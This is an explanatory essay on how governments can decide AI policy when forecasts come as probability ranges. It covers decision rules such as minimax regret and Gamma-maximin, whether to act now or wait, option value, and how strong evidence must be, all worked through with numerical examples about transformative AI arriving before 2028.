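Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. If the true chance of TED-AI is 35%, an official who takes the £30 billion measure has an expected loss £12.5 billion higher than if she had done nothing. If the chance is 65%, her expected loss from doing nothing is £2.5 billion higher than if she had taken the measure. Under minimax regret, she chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is doing nothing.

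Savage stressed that this rule is not ultra-pessimistic, and Manski recommends it for public policy because an option with small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. When the official can only adopt this measure or do nothing, the rule always leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range. The regret from acting when the probability is below the 60% threshold grows at the same rate as the regret from not acting when it is above, so the official acts only if the midpoint is above 60%.

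The rules recommend different choices if the government can carry out an action in part. Manski considers a planner who must choose between two treatments for a group of people who look identical, without knowing which treatment is better. Under minimax regret, the planner gives each treatment to some of the group. Manski compares this to an investor diversifying her portfolio.

Suppose the £30 billion would secure 600 data centres against theft, and the costs and benefits divide evenly among them. Securing 100 of them gives a regret of £2.08 billion whether the chance of TED-AI is 35% or 65%. That is less than the £2.5 billion the official risks by securing none, so under minimax regret she would secure 100. She would still secure none under the midpoint rule, and all 600 under Gamma-maximin. Partial adoption does not work for every policy. A pause that bound one company in six would probably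 achieve much less than a sixth of the benefit, because the other companies would carry on.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on a third option that the official rejects. Suppose an adviser adds a full measure that costs £50 billion and prevents the whole loss.

| Option | Expected loss at 35% | Expected loss at 65% | Largest regret |
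|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £35 billion | £65 billion | £15 billion |
| Half measure, £30 billion | £47.5 billion | £62.5 billion | £12.5 billion |
| Full measure, £50 billion | £50 billion | £50 billion | £15 billion |

The official had preferred doing nothing to the half measure. Now she chooses the half measure, although she has learned nothing new about TED-AI and does not want the full measure. An adviser who favoured the half measure could get it adopted just by putting the right alternative on the list.

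### Rules that leave the choice open

The half measure in the table is also never the best option. Doing nothing is better if the chance of TED-AI is below 50%, and the full measure is better if it is above. E-admissibility allows only options that are best at some probability in the range, so it rules out the half measure. Its best-known advocates are the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi.

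The statistician Peter Walley preferred maximality, which rejects an option only if a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. This rule permits the half measure, because doing nothing is worse at 65% and the full measure is worse at 35%. Maximality is the more permissive rule when there are at least three options, but with only two, both rules normally permit the same ones.

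Neither rule specifies how cautious the official should be. Under both, a narrower range never permits more options than a wider one, which is sensible, but they often permit too many. They allow either choice on the £30 billion measure, and would still do so if its price fell to £29 billion. This means she is not merely indifferent, because if she were, a saving of £1 billion would decide her choice.

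Officials still have to choose among the remaining options, and their reason for choosing one may have little to do with the forecast. Levi allows a further test based on people's values, such as comparing the options' worst cases. Seamus Bradley applied Levi's and Walley's rules to climate policy and reached largely negative conclusions, finding that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

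### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

All these rules use the same range whether the government is spending thousands or billions. Hill thinks this is a mistake. He argues that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confident people should be in a belief before they rely on it. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) sets out this principle formally.

Hill replaces the single range with several, one inside another. A forecaster might hold with limited confidence that the chance of TED-AI is 45-55%, and with much more confidence that it is 35-65%. The official decides how much confidence a decision requires, picks the range held with that much confidence, and applies whichever decision rule she prefers to it.

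Suppose a town council and the government both use Gamma-maximin for similar decisions, but the council's costs and losses are in millions of pounds instead of billions. If the council considers limited confidence enough, it uses a range of 45-55%. Its worst case is then £57.5 million with the measure and £55 million without it, so it does nothing. The government wants more confidence, so it uses 35-65% and takes the measure. Every other rule in this section would give both the same advice, because their costs and losses are in the same proportion.

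Climate scientists already report beliefs in roughly this form. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the IPCC's estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC has high confidence that this warming is likely to be 2.5-4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

An advantage of this approach is that experts supply the ranges and their confidence in each, while the minister decides how much confidence the decision requires. It doesn't include a rule for setting that requirement, though, and in AI policy the stakes of doing nothing may be as high as those of acting. If she demands high confidence, she may be left with a range like 5-90%. Maximality would then permit almost any action, while Gamma-maximin would have her plan for 90%.

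### Who drew up the range, and which harms it covers

Hill also explains why it is hard to interpret a range that someone uses with a worst-case rule. If Ann plans for 65% and Bob for 55%, Ann may have seen different evidence or may dislike uncertainty more, and we can't tell which from her choices. Someone who uses a range of 35-65% and considers only the worst case plans for 65%. So does someone who uses 20-80% with the Hurwicz rule and puts 75% of the weight on the worst case. A forecaster who chooses how wide to make her range may therefore be making part of the minister's decision without either of them noticing.

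In the example, Gamma-maximin depends entirely on the top of the range. If 35-65% is the spread of six authors' estimates and the highest falls from 65% to 59%, the official drops the £30 billion measure, even if the other five estimates stay the same. But she still takes the measure if the lowest estimate falls from 35% to 2%. Anyone who wants the measure therefore only has to find one forecaster above 60% whom the official is willing to include.

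The result also depends on which harms the official counts. Suppose the measure is a pause, and some experts fear that it would let a less careful developer take the lead, causing an extra loss of £60 billion. They put the chance of that at 0-20%, so the expected extra loss is between zero and £12 billion. If the official includes it, her worst case with the pause rises from £62.5 billion to £74.5 billion. That is more than the £65 billion for doing nothing, so under the same cautious rule she would now reject the pause.

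Both sides of the debate about a pause can present themselves as the cautious one. An official who uses a worst-case rule should at least list the harms of acting and of not acting with equal care. She should also finalize that list and decide whose estimates count before she sees the result.

### Two bets that nobody should refuse

Some philosophers think these difficulties show that it is irrational to have a range at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who receives two offers, one straight after the other. Applied to TED-AI, they are:

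- Bet A loses £10 if TED-AI arrives before 2028 and wins £15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins £15 if TED-AI arrives before 2028 and loses £10 if it doesn't.

She knows that both offers are coming, cares only about the money, and will not change her mind about TED-AI between them. Taking both bets gains her £5 whatever happens, so refusing both makes no sense.

Nobody with a single probability would refuse both bets, because bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But for someone whose range is 35–65%, each bet has an expected value somewhere between −£1.25 and £6.25. Under Gamma-maximin, she refuses both if she judges each bet separately. Under E-admissibility or maximality, she is free to refuse both. Elga concludes that rational people always have precise probabilities, although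 two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones.

One of several responses Elga considers is the midpoint rule. Under it she would take at least one bet, but she would also have to value a £100 ticket on TED-AI at exactly £50. He asks how evidence too thin to justify a probability of exactly 50% could justify a price of exactly £50. In a later correction, Elga accepted Sarah Moss's finding that people who use midpoints may make a set of bets that no one with precise probabilities would make. The three £40 tickets above show how that can happen.

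Another suggestion is that people narrow their range when they act. On this view, someone who refuses bet A would commit herself to a probability of at least 60%, and would then want bet B. Elga replies that choosing a raincoat over a suede jacket should not make anyone more confident that it will rain.

### Planning ahead, and other replies

A more natural answer is that when she turns down bet A, she should plan to take bet B, and then take it. Elga objects that once bet A is gone, bet B has exactly the same consequences as it would if nobody had ever offered her bet A. Since she cares only about money, he doesn't see why a past plan should oblige her to take bet B.

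She may not need to commit herself if she looks ahead. Suppose she uses Gamma-maximin and considers her total winnings. If she has already taken bet A, taking bet B guarantees her £5, while refusing it leaves her with a worst case of −£1.25, so she will take it. If she has refused bet A, she will refuse bet B too and win nothing. She can work this out before the first offer, so she takes both bets.

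Chandler argued in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one rule for ranges satisfies a weaker version of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Elga has acknowledged that some rules forbid refusing both bets. But looking ahead does not help someone who follows maximality, because after refusing bet A they are still free to refuse bet B.

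Bradley and Steele accept that freedom in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014). They think Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also point out that his argument would require people to have exact values as well as exact probabilities. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine may turn down a series of offers that would have left her better off, but few people would conclude that she must be able to put an exact value on each career.

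Joyce argues for ranges because evidence can be thin, not because of how people bet, and he thinks the argument holds even for someone with unlimited time and intelligence. He also argues that choices are a poor guide to what people believe, because a person who has to pick one of two options may do so without thinking it better. On this view, a range could be the most accurate description of what the evidence supports even if nobody found a satisfactory decision rule for ranges. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013) offers another response, which treats an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness.

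Elga's argument shows that caution can be expensive when people apply it to one decision at a time, as governments often do. Suppose the labour ministry is considering a retraining programme that would gain £15 billion if TED-AI arrives and lose £10 billion if it doesn't. The education ministry is considering more places in law and accountancy schools, which would lose £10 billion if TED-AI arrives and gain £15 billion if it doesn't. If each ministry applies Gamma-maximin to its own proposal, both proposals will be rejected, and the government will give up a certain £5 billion. A finance ministry that looked at both proposals together would approve them. Elga's argument does not show, however, that AI Futures should have replaced 35-65% with one number.

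His objection to planning is also weaker for governments than for his imaginary bettor. Companies hire staff and other countries sign agreements because they expect a government to follow its plans. This gives the government a reason to follow them that the bettor, who cares only about her winnings, doesn't have.

### When learning widens the range

New information can widen an imprecise probability, though people usually expect it to reduce uncertainty. Philosophers call this dilation. In the standard example, from the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the claim facing up, which means it landed heads only if the claim is true. Since you have no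 idea whether it is, your probability of heads widens to 0-100%. It would have widened just as much if the denial had landed face up.

Something similar could happen with AI companies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's latest training run succeeded, and that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 only if it did. If the company is secretive, it delays its next release after a success so that it can use the new model itself. If it is not secretive, it delays the release only after a failure. The official thinks there is a 35-65% chance that the company is secretive, and that this is independent of whether the run succeeded.

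If the company delays the release, the run succeeded only if the company is secretive, so the chance of TED-AI is now 35-65%. If the release is on time, the run succeeded only if the company is not secretive, and the chance is again 35-65%. The official started with exactly 50%, so either piece of news widens her estimate.

Joyce helps explain this by treating a person's range as a committee whose members each have a precise probability. A member who is 65% sure that the company is secretive will take a delay as a sign of success, and one who is 35% sure will take it as a sign of failure. They agreed about TED-AI before the news and disagree afterwards, although each has responded sensibly. The range is 35-65% after either a delay or an on-time release, but the members who give TED-AI a high chance after a delay would give it a low chance after an on-time release.

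Dilation still causes trouble for decisions. Before the news, the official's probability is 50%, so she should not take the £30 billion measure, because its expected loss is £55 billion, compared with £50 billion for doing nothing. After either piece of news, under Gamma-maximin she should plan for 65% and take the measure. She can foresee this, so she now expects the news to cost her £5 billion and would pay not to hear it. Pedersen and Wheeler (2015) explain in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* that critics say this conflicts with a principle named after I. J. Good, under which people should put off a final decision if they can first learn something relevant for free.

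She can avoid the loss by deciding in advance how to respond to each possible piece of news. Doing nothing in all cases has an expected loss of £50 billion, whatever the chance that the company is secretive. Taking the measure only after a delay, or only after an on-time release, could have an expected loss of up to £56.25 billion. If she applies gamma-maximin to whole plans, she will therefore choose to do nothing, whatever the release date. But she has to keep to that plan after the news has widened her range, when applying the same rule again would lead her to take the measure.

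An official who starts with the widest possible range, 0-100%, to avoid such problems faces a different one, because evidence can't narrow that range unless it settles the question. Bayes' rule never moves the committee members who start at 0% or 100%, and after inconclusive evidence the other members still cover every probability in between. The official's range for TED-AI would stay at 0-100% until TED-AI arrived or the deadline passed.

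## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The rules in the previous section treat a decision as one the official must make today. Often she could instead wait a few months and decide with more evidence. Whether she should wait depends on the probability of TED-AI, how long the measure takes to prepare, how easily the government could reverse it, and how much she is likely to learn in the meantime.

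Preparation time alone can be enough to determine whether to act now or wait. Assume that TED-AI will arrive in 2027 and is equally likely to come in any month. A security programme that takes nine months to set up has a 25% chance of being ready before TED-AI arrives if work starts on 1 January, and no chance if work starts on 1 April. A reporting rule that takes two months has an 83% chance if work starts in January and a 58% chance if it starts in April. Waiting three months therefore eliminates the security programme's chance of being ready in time but reduces the reporting rule's chance by less than a third.

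### Never, later or now

The measure described earlier costs £10 billion and halves a loss of £100 billion. This example assumes that if the government adopts it six months later, it still costs £10 billion but removes only a quarter of the loss. By then, a warning sign may have appeared, such as an AI system completing a long research project without help. The example also assumes that this sign appears in 80% of cases where TED-AI is coming before 2028 and in 20% of cases where it is not.

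Let p be the chance that TED-AI is coming. An official who waits for the sign pays for the measure only if she sees it, which has a probability of 0.8p + 0.2(1−p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. If TED-AI is coming, there is an 80% chance that she sees the sign and loses 75, and a 20% chance that she misses it and loses 100. The expected losses, in billions of pounds, are:

never acting: 100p

waiting for the sign: 10(0.2 + 0.6p) + p(0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 100) = 2 + 86p

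acting now: 10 + 50p

| Chance of TED-AI | Never acting | Waiting for the sign | Acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 18% | 18.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| 35% | 35.0 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
| 65% | 65.0 | 57.9 | 42.5 |

Doing nothing is best if the chance of TED-AI is below about 14%, waiting is best from 14% to 22%, and acting now is best above 22%. Late action removes 25 and costs 10, so it is worth taking only if the chance has risen above 40% by then. Someone who starts below 14% would still be below 40% after seeing the sign, so she has no reason to wait for it.

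Acting now is the best choice at every probability from 35% to 65%. A range of 5-65% spans all three zones, so she would need a decision rule or better evidence. A mistake near a boundary costs relatively little: at 25%, for example, waiting is only £1 billion worse than acting now.

The zones move a long way when a single assumption changes:

| Change | Do nothing | Wait | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
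| None | below 14% | 14-22% | above 22% |
| Late action still halves the loss | below 6% | 6-50% | above 50% |
| The sign appears in 60% and 40% of cases, instead of 80% and 20% | below 20% | never best | above 20% |
| Acting does lasting harm of 20 if TED-AI was not coming | below 33% | 33-46% | above 46% |

If delay does not weaken the measure, the probability that separates waiting from acting falls in the middle of the AI Futures range. Two officials could then accept the same forecast and disagree about whether to act this month. Waiting for the weaker warning sign is never worthwhile, because the official would miss too many real arrivals and respond to too many false alarms.

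### Option value, and what cannot be undone

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed choices such as whether to develop a wild area. A government that preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built there. If it expects to learn more about what the land is worth, keeping the choice open has value, which economists call option value. A comparison that uses only today's average estimates omits this value and so favours irreversible development too often.

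In the timing example, never acting and acting now both have an expected loss of £20 billion when the chance of TED-AI is 20%. An official who did not consider waiting would be indifferent between them. Waiting has an expected loss of £19.2 billion, so the option to wait is worth £0.8 billion.

A measure that she can cancel also gives her an option. Suppose half the £10 billion is due only after six months, and she can cancel then if no sign has appeared, giving up all the protection. Starting on those terms has an expected loss of 6 + 63p, which is lower than the expected loss from waiting if p is above 17%. Without the option to cancel, p would have to be above 22%. She should therefore be willing to start a reversible measure at a lower probability. If p is above 31%, she should continue the measure even if the sign doesn't appear.

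In Arrow and Fisher's example, a government keeps its options open by doing nothing because the land stays as it is, but AI companies keep building while a government waits. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test took place three years later. The article offers this as a model of discipline, and it is a good one, but the project could delay its own test until it had an answer. A ministry studying TED-AI cannot delay development unless it first restrains the companies.

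If TED-AI could do permanent harm, option value favours slowing its development. But the effects of a policy can also be permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress now depends on a surge of investment and that investors are easily frightened. Without that momentum, only gradual improvements in computer chips would drive AI forward, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

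In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace argues that there is little risk of a pause lasting for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget about such a valuable technology. She compares this worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little.

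wolajacy's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent loss, since chips would go on improving. But a delay of decades would still be a heavy cost, and Grace gives no estimate of how likely one is. The timing example shows how much this matters. Suppose a measure does lasting harm if TED-AI was not coming, by holding back useful and harmless AI. At a 35% chance of TED-AI, acting now stops being best once that harm exceeds about £9 billion. At 65%, the figure is £55 billion. Someone who shares wolajacy's view should also count the benefits lost when TED-AI was coming, which would raise the cost of acting in every case.

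### If the answers come too late

Waiting is pointless if no useful evidence will arrive in time. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues this in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The 50%, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects several basic disputes about AI and its safety. He expects these disputes to remain open until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

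According to Glavred's Russian-language report *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, Irving used to say 10-90% because he didn't think he could be more exact. He later decided that the honest course was to give the middle of that range, 50%. He doesn't expect his probability to leave the range until people have either survived or died.

In the timing example, the official would learn nothing from a sign that is equally likely whether or not TED-AI is coming. Waiting would then never be best, so she would act now if she put the probability above 20% and do nothing if she put it below. If Irving is right that the evidence won't be informative, there is no reason to wait, but his case for acting now also depends on his high probability. A sceptic who put the risk at 5% and also expected to learn nothing would do nothing.

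Evidence could also change which measures are worth taking while his probability stays within 10-90%. A fall from 50% to 10%, for example, would put it below the action threshold of many measures.

Evidence about when powerful AI will arrive has come quickly. Lifland, quoted by thezvi, says the METR reportHas moved his median date for a SAR from around 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's estimate was close to 2. The workplace data from OpenAI and Google that Naam uses pointed the other way.

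An official who waited six more months would therefore probably learn something about whether TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Waiting looks less useful for Irving's main concern, which is what such an AI would do. The sceptics and worried specialists in the 2023 experiment disagreed about that, and they did not expect the next few years to settle much of the dispute.

The value of waiting also depends on how long people could still intervene after a warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He estimates a 25% chance that the time between AGI and the point when humans could no longer stop a hostile AI will be less than three years, and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. He calls these figures a hand-wavy attempt to multiply some of his other estimates. Lifland, by contrast, is very worried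 that humanity might lose control within three to 12 months. A six-month delay after a clear warning would usually do limited damage on Alexander's figures, but if Lifland's fear is correct, any measure adopted after the warning might achieve nothing.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

All these calculations assume that officials should use forecasters' probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Normal Tech, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption for the risk of human extinction. They identify three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and conclude that each fails.

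Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement. Insurers can use past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with records of thousands of small impacts. But nothing comparable to extinction by AI has ever happened, and nobody has a model like the astronomers' for AI. People's judgements therefore vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

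A good track record also cannot show whom to trust about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she never goes below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the 1% floor worsens her average Brier score by only about 0.0000003. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before the first forecaster could be expected to have the better score with 95% confidence.

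They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to explain why it restricts what people may do, and that "a forecaster said 10%" is not an explanation. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Much of this doesn't apply to TED-AI. Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in October 2026 as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and stressed that they object only to numbers for existential risk. They think forecasts of milestones are more achievable, and mainly complain that the definitions are vague or too easy to meet. Narayanan even advises the LEAP panel. The problem with tiny probabilities also doesn't arise at 35-65%. If a forecaster gave 50% to events that really had a 2% chance, about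 five independent questions would, on average, favour a rival who said 2% by 20 to 1.

Their objection still applies to the estimate of the loss, however. An official who puts the loss from TED-AI at £100 billion has already judged how dangerous it would be. If she includes some chance of extinction, the figure might be a thousand times larger, and the threshold for the £10 billion measure would fall from 20% to 0.02%. It would then hardly matter whether the forecast is 35% or 2%, since both are far above the threshold. Homeland Security Newswire makes the same complaint, that almost any cost looks tolerable once the calculation includes extinction. She should therefore show the result with and without the loss from extinction.

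Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has estimated it, just less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also an estimate, and she asked how large the increase would be. Their preference for policies that suit a range of estimates also leaves open which range they mean.

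She also shows how numbers can summarise evidence that words leave unclear. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators wrote that it would not, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before it began. But that question had a deadline and a clear answer, so the example doesn't show that similar figures for extinction would be reliable.

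Another of Hickman's examples contains a small error. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. After the attack, the sceptic raises the risk to one in a thousand. A consistent forecaster couldn't do this, because an event with a 1% chance can multiply her earlier probability by at most 100. If anything, the mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" and then "a bit more likely".

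Some reply that refusing to estimate a risk still implies an estimate. That seems right, but it doesn't make any particular number reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it while still insisting that those who want to restrict others should carry the burden of proof. The strongest challenge came from a reader of their essay, who asked: if policies should do some good when the risk is negligible, shouldn't they also do some good when it is high?

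Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which has AI forecasters predict disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe whether the smaller disasters happen, and their frequency might be evidence of how likely the larger ones are. Astronomers do much the same with asteroids, but the link between a costly software failure and an AI takeover is less clear than the physics that connects small impacts to large ones.

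### Plans that work either way

Robust decision-making is a way to choose a policy without first agreeing on a probability. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed it for long-term policy. Analysts test a candidate plan against many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it does badly, and revise it to handle them. They want a plan that does acceptably under all the combinations, even if it is never the best.

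Suppose an official accepts any plan whose largest regret is £10 billion or less. She tests the three options in the timing example against a range of 5-65%.

| Largest regret (£ billion) | Never acting | Waiting for the sign | Acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measure | 22.5 | 15.4 | 7.5 |
| Measure that does lasting harm of 20 if TED-AI was not coming | 15.5 | 9.8 | 26.5 |

Only acting now passes for the original measure, because the most she can waste is its cost. If the measure might do lasting harm, only waiting passes. A wide range can therefore support acting early on one proposal and waiting on another. The method still requires judgement, because the result depends on where she sets the limit and which possibilities she includes.

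Mowshowitz applies the same idea informally when he says that a plan must work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. He advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with things looking mostly normal (thezvi, *AI #194*). A licensing system that starts in 2029 would be too late if the events come in 2027, and a ministry that spends its entire five-year safety budget in 2027 would have nothing left if they come later. An emergency law that takes effect at once, expires after a year and allows renewal could work in both cases, provided that parliament would renew it after a quiet year.

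Mowshowitz expects some people to declare every warning discredited if 2027 passes without a transformation. An official who describes her plan from the start as protection against a 35-65% chance will find it easier to defend in 2028 than one who told the public a crisis was certain.

### Sorting the proposals

Real proposals differ enough in cost, preparation time and reversibility that a government should decide on each one separately. The entries below are rough judgements, not published estimates.

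| Proposal | Cost | Time to prepare | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low | Weeks to months | Easy to repeal |
| Evaluators inside companies | Low to moderate | Weeks with a willing company, longer by law | Easy to end, though secrets may have leaked |
| Protection against theft of models | High | Months to years | Rules can change, but the money is gone |
| Tools for checking and enforcing a pause | Moderate | Months to years | Commits nobody to using them |
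| General resilience, such as pandemic preparedness | Low per person | Years | Useful without TED-AI |
| Pause on frontier development | Very high | Short for one company, long for a treaty | Disputed |

Incident reporting and evaluator access pass the timing test most easily. They cost little and help the government learn, so starting them early makes waiting on everything else more useful. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) describes a plan by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that combines the two. Evaluators would work inside AI companies, check that the companies keep their safety commitments and report incidents. His second step is for leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and his third is for governments to coordinate worldwide. The column notes the suspicion that the companies want a comfortable cartel,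 which is a reason to treat the second step separately from the first.

Some of this has begun. The accord that technology leaders signed at the White House allows AI companies to agree on safety standards and calls for embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. But access alone may not produce usable evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones, and the company then redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Companies still decide who gets in. A law could require them to show officials the full findings in confidence, which would matter more to a minister than the number of evaluators.

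Security is harder to postpone because it takes a long time to build and a stolen model can't be recovered. Resilience takes even longer to build, and it is the clearest example of a measure that makes sense at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in Normal Tech, cites a 2019 estimate that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost most countries $1-2 per person a year. Governments ignored most of the recommendations that at least 11 panels and commissions had made since 2009, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed, so low cost and solid evidence evidently don't guarantee action. And if the risk from TED-AI is high, preparing for pandemics addresses only part of it.

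Whether to pause now or wait is the hardest of these decisions, but preparing for a pause is a separate and much cheaper one. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to support work on the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In the timing example, if spending £2 billion on preparation now would let the government act in six months with no loss of effect, preparing and then waiting for the sign would have an expected loss of 4 + 66p. This is the best option when p is between about 12% and 37.5%, and acting now is best above that.

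Acting now would still be the better choice across most of the AI Futures range, but at 35% the two options are almost equal. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down already, partly to gain time to build the security and institutions that would let it slow down more sharply later. On that view, a modest slowdown is also a form of preparation. An official who gives TED-AI a 20% probability could reject his slowdown and still fund the tools for a later one, because at that probability preparing and waiting has an expected loss of £17.2 billion, against £20 billion for either acting now or doing nothing.

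## Setting the evidence that would justify action

An official who decides to wait for more evidence should calculate in advance how strong it would have to be to justify acting. If she works this out only after the news arrives, supporters and opponents of a measure will both conclude that they were right.

### How evidence moves a range

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the milestone is near than if it is not. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

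new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the timing example, the warning sign appeared in 80% of cases where TED-AI was coming and 20% of cases where it was not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. A probability of 35% means odds of 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54. Multiplying these odds by 4 gives 2.15, which is a probability of 68%. The same calculation raises 65% to 88%, so a range of 35-65% becomes 68-88% if the sign appears. If it does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1/4, and the range falls to 12-32%.

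A sceptic who starts at 5% reaches only 17% after seeing the sign. That is still below the 20% action threshold for the £10 billion measure, so she would go on opposing it. To find the ratio that would change her mind, we divide the odds at the threshold, t, by the odds at her present estimate, p:

required ratio = [t ÷ (1−t)] ÷ [p ÷ (1−p)]

For her, this is 0.25 ÷ 0.0526, or 4.75. The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move other estimates above ("for") or below ("against") each of three thresholds.

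| Present estimate | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 to 1 for | 12.25 to 1 for | 73.5 to 1 for |
| 5% | already there | 4.75 to 1 for | 28.5 to 1 for |
| 35% | 10.2 to 1 against | 2.2 to 1 against | 2.8 to 1 for |
| 65% | 35.3 to 1 against | 7.4 to 1 against | 1.2 to 1 against |

This suggests a procedure:

1. Find the action threshold for the measure.
2. Take the lowest estimate from anyone credible, and ask what observation would carry it over the threshold.
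3. Take the highest credible estimate, and ask what observation would bring it below.

If the credible estimates run from 5% to 65% and the threshold is 20%, the official needs evidence of at least 4.75 to 1 for TED-AI, or 7.4 to 1 against it, to bring all her advisers to the same side of the threshold. She should also decide beforehand who counts as credible, because including a single adviser at 0.1% would raise the ratio needed in favor from 4.75 to about 250.

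A sign strong enough to justify action today might be too weak in six months, because a measure taken later may prevent less damage. In the timing example, the late measure was worth taking only if the probability had passed 40%, and moving the sceptic from 5% to 40% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12.7.

False alarms also limit how strong a sign can be. A sign that appears 20% of the time when no TED-AI is coming can't have a ratio above 5, even if it never misses a real arrival. A sign that catches 80% of real arrivals reaches a ratio of 12.7 only if its false alarm rate is about 6% or lower.

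The forecasters may disagree about the ratio itself. Someone at 50% might think an AI is four times as likely to complete a long research project without help if TED-AI is near as if it is not. The sceptic, at 5%, might expect such projects soon anyway, and put the chance of seeing one at 60% if TED-AI is near and 40% if it is not. Her ratio is 1.5, so seeing one would move her only from 5% to 7%. The official should therefore ask the sceptic herself what observation would change her mind.

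### What makes evidence decisive

Good evidence for a decision of this kind should meet four criteria:

- Someone named it beforehand, with enough detail to settle whether it has happened.
- It is much likelier on one view than on the other, by the estimate of the people it is supposed to persuade.
- Outsiders can check it.
- It arrives while the measure can still work.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, shows the value of saying early what evidence would change a forecast. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was making staff four times as productive, but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. He defined fourfold productivity to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical employees who all did four hours' work in every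 hour, including meetings and thinking.

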